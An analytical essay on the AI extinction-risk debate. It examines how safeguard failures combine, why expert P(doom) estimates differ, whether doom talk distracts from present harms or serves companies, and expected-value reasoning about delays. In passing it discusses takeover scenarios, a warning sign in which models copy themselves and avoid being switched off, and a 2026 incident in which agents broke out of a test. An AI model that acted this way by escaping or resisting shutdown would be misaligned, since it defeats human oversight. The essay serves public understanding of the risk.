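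The chance that all four safeguards fail depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two equally likely futures: a calm one in which each safeguard fails 20 per cent of the time, and a frantic race between companies in which each fails 80 per cent of the time. Each safeguard still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is about 21 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent if they were independent, because the race weakens them all at once. This is plausible, since companies in a hurry are less likely both to accept a ban and to test their systems properly. Cappelen and colleagues account for this by asking how likely each safeguard is to work *given that the ones before it have failed*. That is the right question, but it makes 50 per cent a more optimistic answer than it first appears.

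The two sums look like opposites, one starting from disaster and the other from survival, but the arithmetic is the same. Both multiply together the chances of everything that has to go wrong. One can even sort Carlsmith's premises roughly into the four safeguards: they would fail 65, 80, 26 and 38 per cent of the time, and the product is 5 per cent again. (The fit isn't exact, since an incentive to deploy AI isn't the same thing as the failure of a ban, and the periods differ.)

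The framing affects which side seems to owe an explanation. Listing the steps to disaster makes the doom camp look as if it's piling up speculation. Cappelen and colleagues say they want to shift the burden of proof to the sceptics by making them explain how humanity survives. They have a point that stories of survival can be speculative too. However, a sceptic doesn't need to know which safeguard will hold, only that at least one very probably will. A sceptic who thinks each of four safeguards has a one in ten chance of failing, even after the others have failed, would put the chance of all four failing at one in ten thousand.

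The chance that AI kills everyone is the combined chance of all the stories that end that way, including the ones nobody has thought of, so it can be much higher than the chance of any one story. Pinker opens his November essay with the more violent ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI covers the prairies with factories, releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and hunts down the survivors with drones. A story this detailed is almost certainly wrong, as its authors would presumably agree, and Pinker is entitled to remind them that the year they had thought most likely was six weeks away.

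Some sceptics do say which assumptions they reject. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls each of them fatally flawed, and suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" to see how much more plausible the argument becomes. AI that could design a deadly virus could also design the vaccine. That would add a layer of defence against an engineered plague, provided that the vaccine arrived in time, but it wouldn't do much about an AI that nobody could switch off. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, tells Mounk that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" out of science fiction, about as worrying as aliens landing tomorrow. This comparison has the same weakness as Ng's about Mars, since it leaves out the billions of dollars that companies are spending to develop AI.

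These calculations all depend on numbers that somebody has to choose. Carlsmith chose his after long argument and then roughly doubled the result. According to Robbins, Pinker called Alexander's estimates of the odds of extinction "moods with decimal points".

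## Why do informed people's estimates differ so widely?

These estimates of P(doom) cover almost the whole scale. Andreessen has put his at zero. LeCun puts his below 0.01 per cent and considers AI less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Amodei has said 25 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 95, while Roman Yampolskiy, co-author of *AI Risk Skepticism*, goes above 99. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, but their estimates are also far apart. Hinton has said 10 to 20 per cent, and Bengio said about 20 per cent in 2023, at least two thousand times LeCun's figure.

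Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which might include outcomes that people survive. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave more than 10 per cent for human extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the British government's AI safety institute, gave 50 per cent, assuming somebody builds superintelligence. The safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future soon after building powerful AI at about 50 per cent, but the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20 per cent. Hinton's personal impression is over 50 per cent, but he lowers it to 10 to 20 per cent to allow for colleagues who disagree with him.

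### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 machine-learning researchers who had published at leading conferences. It gave randomly chosen groups different versions of its question about extinction. One group estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome *resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI*, and their median answer was 10 per cent.

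These answers are inconsistent, because every disaster of the second kind is also one of the first kind. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. People also like round numbers, so a small change in worry can turn a 5 into a 10.

A third group considered only the next hundred years. Its median was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 14.4 per cent. A journalist could therefore accurately report the typical estimate as one in twenty or the average as one in seven. Dates were just as sensitive to wording. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the even-odds date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is presumably a set of tasks. Only about 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and nobody knows whether the others worry more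 or less.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, was 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers, including Alexander, suspected that the participants had never properly engaged with the arguments, so the institute ran a much smaller study that gave participants more time. It shows how much estimates depend on the choice of outcome and period.

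*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the two groups read background material, argued on a forum and held about 35 moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

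The estimates changed little. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the public and political reaction to the newly released GPT-4 rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

Yet the same 22 people look much less divided when the question changes:

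| Outcome and period | Median sceptic | Median worried participant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | about 170 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of several very bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | about 5 |
| Any of the same outcomes within a thousand years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

In the first row, an outcome short of extinction counts only if the population stays below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The last two rows also count AI halving the human population or causing average wellbeing to fall below 4 out of 10.

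The sceptics thought AI might well do terrible harm eventually, but they spread the danger over many centuries, whereas the worried group put nearly all of it before 2100. This is still a large disagreement, because whether a disaster comes in 2050 or 2850 matters a great deal to people alive now and to a company deciding what to release.

### Do the sceptics know less?

The doom camp often suspects that its critics haven't read the arguments. Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. Two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and roughly ten people were AI safety researchers. The experts rated how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

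Field found that people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that a misbehaving AI could always be turned off. He calls this seeing AI as a controllable tool. Other people expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe, which he calls seeing AI as an uncontrollable agent. These are useful descriptions of two outlooks, but correlated answers don't show that experts fall into two separate groups. Experts could just as well lie along a continuum with most near the middle, and the average score for "catastrophic risks are overstated" was close to neutral.

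Many respondents didn't know the literature. About 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well. Those who knew more tended to worry more. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

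Field suggests that unfamiliarity with ideas such as instrumental convergence may explain some of the scepticism, but his evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied. The worried respondents also knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could attribute their worry to unfamiliarity as well.

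The survey included a small experiment that gave the ignorance theory little support. Field had respondents read one of four short texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration stayed near 0.1 per cent even after 80 hours, which is a stronger one. They could also state the other side's case well. When Rosenberg and colleagues had each group list the best arguments against its own position, the lists closely matched what the opponents had written themselves.

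Ignorance probably explains some casual dismissals of AI risk, but not the disagreement among people who have studied the subject, such as LeCun and Bengio.

### Do they expect slower progress?

A more promising explanation is that the camps agree about the present but expect different futures. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested this in *Why They Disagree*, using 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, where prominent people from both camps have explained their views at length. They used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises. They then paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and had the models find where the arguments in each pair diverged.

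If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally, the two columns below would match:

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of underlying disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests discussed present facts a great deal but seldom disagreed about them. Their disagreements were mainly about predictions and definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy are typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether well-behaved AIs could contain the damage when another goes wrong.

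The finding about values deserves some caution. People would rarely argue for extinction on a podcast, so their agreement that it would be bad is weak evidence that they share other values. Bristow and colleagues described differences over whether to put the worst-off or future generations first, but these may not show up in an argument about whether disaster will happen. The models also had to supply unspoken premises in about three-quarters of the arguments. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but their check covered only the extraction. The conclusion depends just as much on how the disagreements were later sorted into kinds.

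In the adversarial collaboration, the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Yet both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90 per cent and the worried group at 88. The sceptics expected a long delay between that point and AI replacing humans as the main force, because some tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might decide not to use what they had built.

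Different expectations about the speed of progress don't fully explain the gap between the sceptics and the worried group. The collaboration tested this by asking participants to suppose that the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070. The median sceptic gave this a 2 per cent chance of happening, and the median worried participant 43 per cent. When they supposed it did happen, the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe rose only to 0.5 per cent, while the worried group's was 26 per cent. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be bad news about the risk, eight thought it would be good news, and four thought it made no difference. Those who thought it would be good news reasoned that such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI.

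The AI Impacts surveys also suggest that the date by which researchers expect advanced AI has limited influence on their estimates of risk. Between 2022 and 2023, their median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved thirteen years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5 per cent.

How well each group has predicted the speed of AI progress does bear on how far to trust its forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters, who were more sceptical, were further off. That's a reason to discount the date of 2450, but it's only weak evidence about whether powerful AI would turn on people once it arrived.

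### Or do they start from different assumptions?

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the dispute stems from views that have little to do with AI. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard, while the worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both are reasonable starting points, and AI might turn out to fit either.

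Suppose that one person starts at 0.1 per cent and another at 25. A striking experiment then comes out, and both agree that it is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Applying the standard rule for updating probabilities, the first person should go to about 1 per cent and the second to about 77. They've seen the same evidence and agreed on its weight, and the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76. (The numbers are invented, but the first two are the medians with which the groups began.)

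The groups also differed over what counts as evidence. The worried participants were more willing to rely on a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see an AI do something dangerous. The podcast study offers weak support for this difference. Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47.

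Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the project, disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that the worried side has to rely on theory, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while someone predicting a break with the past needs to explain why the past is a poor guide. Another reader agreed but thought this weakened the worried side's case, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. In that reader's view, a complicated argument probably isn't good enough if it can't bring a group with excellent forecasting records to an estimate of even 1 or 2 per cent.

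This is the best objection to high estimates that the study produced. However, superforecasters earned their records on questions about events a few months to two years ahead. Assuming that things will carry on as before usually works over such short periods, but it fails when something new changes the conditions.

Of the three explanations, different starting assumptions fit the data best, with speed contributing and knowledge mattering least. But that explanation also has the weakest test behind it. Rosenberg and colleagues arrived at it by reading what 22 people wrote, all chosen because they disagreed. The two groups also moved in different social circles, which might have caused their assumptions or resulted from them.

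### What would change their minds?

The collaboration's main task was to find events before the end of 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. Two stood out, because nearly everyone agreed that they would be bad signs:

- **Autonomous survival.** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group concludes that leading models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.
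- **A sudden jump in efficiency.** Within a single month, the computing power needed to match the best performance in a major field of AI falls a hundredfold. Participants took this as a sign that AI was improving itself.

If the first happened, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it didn't, the median worried participant's would fall from 25 to about 23 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether it happened would close about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair, or roughly one percentage point. Most of that narrowing comes from the case in which it doesn't happen. In their worked example, a discovery of these abilities would widen the gap from about 23 points to 30, because the worried person's estimate would rise by much more than the sceptic's.

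The sceptics' estimates were so low that they couldn't consistently expect to raise them much. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't also see a 20 per cent chance of soon putting it at 1 per cent, because that possibility alone would make today's estimate at least 0.2 per cent (20 per cent of 1 per cent). In line with this, the sceptics gave the first event a 1 per cent chance, while the worried group gave it 25 per cent.

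The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 meets only part of the agreed test, which also requires that the AI be able to replicate and to keep running when people try to stop it.

Other events would move only one side. An AI that autonomously swung a democratic election, or two AI-caused disasters with a rising death toll, would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1 per cent or a little more. A theoretical solution to alignment that most careful experts accepted would lower the worried group's estimate to 2 per cent but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Each group would also pay attention if its own kind of expert had second thoughts. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would drop to 6 per cent, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. One explained that the researchers hadn't convinced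 him before, so he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They consider three ways to justify such a number. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. The second is to calculate the odds from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and they argue that a government needs a better reason than that to restrict what people may do, even if the judgement is expressed as a percentage.

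They add that forecasters' skill at this kind of question is nearly impossible to check. Suppose one forecaster gives every unlikely disaster a 1 in 100 chance and another gives 1 in 1,000. A hundred independent cases without a disaster would not rule out the higher figure, because even if it were correct, such a run would happen more than a third of the time. It would take about 300 cases without a disaster to cast serious doubt on it. No one has a record that long, and human extinction could happen only once.

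The surveys support much of this complaint. Adding a few words to the question doubled the researchers' median estimate. The sceptics in the collaboration broadly agreed with one another, yet their final estimates ranged from one in a million to one in fifty. Many participants on both sides said that nobody should put much trust in forecasts this far ahead.

The usual reply is that whatever a government does implies a probability, even if it refuses to name one. Suppose that a safety measure costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that the government values preventing the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The measure is then worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1 per cent. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as though the risk were lower than that.

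This reply is correct, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. A decision shows only whether the decision-maker's estimate is above or below a threshold, and in this example the median sceptic's estimate is right at the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor can also answer that some measures are worth taking for other reasons, so nobody has to settle the probability first. Publishing an estimate is still modestly useful because it lets other people see what its author assumed and where they disagree.

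The differences between estimates may also matter less to policy than the dispute over them suggests. Several of the collaboration's sceptics thought their own low estimates were alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another wrote that policy should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity, because both were far too high.

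## Does talk of remote risks distract from present harms or serve the companies?

Someone can agree that even a 1 per cent risk of losing most of humanity is too high and still think people talk about it too much. Critics complain that such talk draws attention away from the harm AI already does through biased decisions, surveillance, bad working conditions and fraud, and that it serves the companies that build AI. People often make both complaints at once, but the two need different evidence because either could be true without the other. For example, companies could profit from fear of extinction even if legislators dealt with bias well.

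### The case that it distracts

In March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues answered it in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they complained that the letter ignored how companies were already exploiting workers and taking people's data to make products that enrich a few, flooding the public with synthetic media, and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, including gig workers, artists, and workers traumatized by filtering the systems' outputs.

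The statement blamed these omissions on longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. Gebru and Torres developed this criticism into a paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these beliefs descend from twentieth-century eugenics and inspired the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They also argue that developers use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm they do to marginalised groups. Jaiswal highlights the paper's engineering argument that nobody can build a system to be safe without defining what it is for. Bridge engineers know what load to test for, but developers of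 a system meant to do everything have no such specification.

The engineering argument is stronger than the genealogical one. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the acronym helps outsiders see what Yudkowsky and Andreessen have in common, such as the assumption that the future will soon get very strange. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. People who expect that AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years worry about AI, while those who don't worry more about climate change. We can't tell which group is right by tracing where its ideas came from. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

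AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, makes a more careful version of the complaint in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists weigh them. Multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a practically endless line of future generations gives a result that outweighs any harm to people alive now. They conclude that work on present harms and work on remote ones could in theory help each other, but not while one side uses a method that always puts the other's concerns second. They also suspect that longtermists overlook slower routes to disaster, such as human rights violations that erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against any existential threat. They acknowledge that this suspicion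 needs empirical research.

Their criticism holds against people who rely on future generations to make a tiny probability matter, but many in the doom camp don't need to. A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion living people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, without counting anyone unborn. Brennan makes a similar point about motives, saying that nobody seems to have rearranged their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous AI.

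Loi and colleagues also point to money, including $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. This takes money away from work on present harms only if it would otherwise have funded that work. According to Brennan, Open Philanthropy divides its giving between present and future people, so the money might well have gone to malaria nets rather than research on biased software. Crowding out may be more likely in careers. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that young researchers choose to work on superintelligence rather than present harms because they see more money and prestige there. This is plausible, though he offers no figures.

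### What happens when people read about extinction?

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data, so they couldn't pick convenient ones afterwards.

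Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content differed. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

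The extinction headlines modestly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table compares views of *immediate* risks between people who read those headlines and the control group. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as a sign that a difference isn't just chance.

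| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about extinction distracted people, these changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, including the only one with a p-value below 0.05. The exception is in Study 2, where the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by almost half a point, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop didn't recur in Study 3, which is more reliable because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement. In Study 2, each participant rated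 only one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and similarly found that harms to jobs, relationships and mental health worried people more than extinction did. They argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in the scenario. Several of these researchers work for campaigning or communications organisations, so they have a professional interest in better messages, but their findings hardly suggest that the public is preoccupied with extinction.

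### Attention is scarcer in a parliament

A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, because worrying about one doesn't prevent worrying about the other. But the two may still compete for space on a newspaper's front page or time in a parliamentary committee's hearings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. Hoes herself was cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

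Blake Richards, a co-author of Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, says talk of extinction could crowd out present harms because politicians remember only a few points from any meeting. They will certainly remember the one about human extinction, he says, and it then takes the place of a duller point, such as a warning not to use biased models for mortgage decisions.

O'Sullivan thinks this has already happened to legislation. His main American example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, which covered civil rights, labour and discrimination but reserved its strongest requirements for the largest models. Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks, and even the European Union's AI Act, which regulates present harms, has a section on the systemic risks of powerful models. Loi and colleagues add that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a fellow in the office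 of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.

These examples show that people worried about remote risks got access and some of the rules they wanted. They don't show that anyone got weaker protection from bias as a result, and the European law dealt with both remote risks and bias. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

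Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, find the same gap in the distraction argument generally. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy discussions, and turns companies' and legislators' attention to the future. They reply that the argument needs evidence that the talk caused each effect, and that even a real effect might not reduce work on present harms. For example, more money for AI research could pay for work on both existential risk and present harms.

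They're right that evidence is missing, but that doesn't show there is no effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the sensible middle position that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for funding, expertise and regulatory attention. To settle it, researchers would have to count the hearings, news stories and grants devoted to present harms, as well as measure their share of the total. Suppose a committee used to hold two hearings a year on AI, both about discrimination, and now holds ten, four of them about discrimination. Discrimination's share has fallen from 100 to 40 per cent, but the number of hearings on it has doubled.

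### How doom could be good for business

There are three main versions of the charge that the talk serves the companies, and they aren't equally convincing.

The simplest argument is that talk of doom is advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker of DAIR calling the 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". O’Sullivan argues that the story helps to justify enormous valuations, because ordinary measures of profit seem irrelevant for a company building humanity's last invention. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment soared (funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion), but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. That seems right for most of the increase,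 because investors had a working product to look at, although some may also have liked the grander story.

A second version is that companies use remote risks to get rules that suit them. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns rules meant to protect the public to its own advantage. A $10 million testing requirement is trivial for a company that spends $10 billion a year, but it would bankrupt a startup with $10 million in the bank. Tan makes this complaint from the accelerationist side, so it isn't only a left-wing suspicion. Other critics say executives want self-regulation, or rules about a distant future that don't affect today's products. Loi and colleagues observe that superintelligence doesn't threaten ordinary profits, because they are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. But strict rules that drive out rivals and weak rules that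 barely affect anyone are different goals, and evidence that a company wants one isn't evidence that it wants the other.

The charge that doom talk shifts blame from the firm to the machine seems the strongest of the three. DAIR complained in its statement that talk of powerful digital minds "misattributes agency", when the builders are the ones accountable. Gebru told TIME that many people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and that this helps to hide the badly paid workers behind it. Even an accurate sentence such as "the agents broke into Hugging Face" leaves out that OpenAI trained the agents, designed the test and ran it. Still, believing that AI might escape control doesn't excuse anyone who builds it. Yudkowsky holds that belief and thinks the builders should stop.

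### Doubt can be good for business too

The opposite suspicion, that companies play down risks to protect themselves, has a longer history. In the 1950s, tobacco companies began responding to evidence about cancer by insisting that the science was unsettled, and the fossil fuel industry later did the same about acid rain and global warming. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* reports that experts for Meta and YouTube used this defence in a lawsuit over addictive design, calling the evidence of harm too weak. It contrasts this with AI executives, who point to future threats instead of demanding more research. But the same industry could use either approach, depending on which suits it.

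In 2018 there were only hints that companies were promoting doubt about superintelligence in this way. None was running an advertising campaign against the idea, and of 45 projects then trying to build general AI, only two dismissed the risks. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had expressed scepticism, and both companies had reason to avoid regulation. Academics might play down superintelligence to protect their reputation, because extravagant predictions had embarrassed the field before. In the 1970s the British government's research council slashed its funding for AI after a critical report.

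Doubt about the risks could also protect AI companies better than it protected tobacco companies. Outside doctors could study smokers, but many of the people who best understand advanced AI are paid to build it. And no one can safely test whether a superintelligence is dangerous by building one.

### What a motive can show

Companies can therefore profit from both fear and doubt. If a profit motive refuted a claim, it would refute both the claim that the danger is real and the claim that it isn't. A motive affects how much weight a person's word deserves. Suppose, using invented figures, that an executive would warn of extinction 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't, because the warning attracts investors. Hearing the warning should then raise a listener's estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to only about 13 per cent. The motive weakens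 the warning as evidence of danger without making it evidence that the danger is imaginary.

Some people who warn about remote risks have no commercial motive. Alexander pointed out in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that the worry came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky before technology companies took it up. In TIME, volunteers who helped to organise the extinction statement replied that most signatories were academics who didn't work for industry. DAIR answers that many academics depend on Silicon Valley's money, which is a fair warning but can't apply to everyone. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and his warning deserves more weight than one from somebody raising money. Executives may also sincerely believe claims that benefit their companies. Helen Toner, formerly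 on OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that policy discussions often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the companies' own scientists and engineers pursue it in earnest.

Capture is a claim about rules, so the rules are the place to look for it:

- Who gets an exemption? Sparing small developers counts against the theory that large firms want to crush them. Sparing models already on the market would favour established companies.
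- What does a company ask for in private? If it praises regulation in speeches while its lobbyists remove every duty that would cost it money, its public concern is worth little.
- Does it treat present harms the same way? A company that supports rules on extinction and fights rules on discrimination or workers' rights fits the critics' description well.
- Does it keep supporting a rule that delays its own product?

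Biden's order is a poor example of large firms shutting out small ones, because its heaviest duties applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which few companies could afford. A fixed threshold could still catch smaller firms later, as computing gets cheaper. The order would fit the theory of weak rules better if sharing safety information had cost the large companies almost nothing, but we can't tell from its wording alone whether it did.

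### Rules that serve both concerns

Some rules would help against both present harms and remote risks. If developers had to report serious incidents, a regulator could learn about a lending model that rejects qualified applicants and about an agent that escapes its test environment. Independent auditors could examine a model for both discrimination and dangerous abilities, using much of the same access to its records. Richards and two of his co-authors have suggested audits as common ground, along with systems whose reasoning people can inspect and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. DAIR demands that developers document their training data and models, which would also make audits easier.

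Present harms may also make remote ones more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can raise existential risk by damaging society and politics, even if nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence. Loi and colleagues think longtermists neglect a similar route from rights violations to catastrophe. The paper's argument gives people who care mainly about extinction a reason to care about today's systems, although somebody still has to show how large the effect is.

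Shared rules wouldn't remove every conflict. Auditors have limited time, and testing whether a model can help make a pathogen takes different skills from testing whether it treats job applicants fairly. The rules could also exclude some harms, depending on how they define an incident. A law that requires reports only after mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage wouldn't cover a borrower whom a model unfairly rejected, and one that covers only discrimination wouldn't cover an AI agent that escaped its developer's control.

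## How should a small or unknown chance of catastrophe be weighed?

People can support audits and incident reports without agreeing on how likely extinction is, because these measures take little money or effort. Delaying a powerful AI system could mean a much greater sacrifice, because the system might have helped doctors save lives in the meantime.

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a new system now carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. If its developer waits a year, researchers can remove the danger, but 600,000 people will die for lack of the system's medical discoveries. Whether the developer should wait depends partly on whether it should minimize expected losses, guard against the worst case, or ignore chances below a certain size.

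### Counting expected deaths

To work out an expected value, one multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A thousandth of 8 billion is 8 million, so releasing the system now costs 8 million expected deaths, while waiting costs 600,000. By this rule the developer should wait. (American judges have used a similar comparison to decide whether somebody was careless.)

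The two options are equally bad when the chance of extinction is 600,000 divided by 8 billion, which is 0.0075 per cent, or about 1 in 13,000. If waiting would remove only a tenth of the risk, the break-even chance is ten times higher, at 0.075 per cent. Waiting is still better at 1 in 1,000, but only narrowly, because it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, compared with the 600,000 on the other side.

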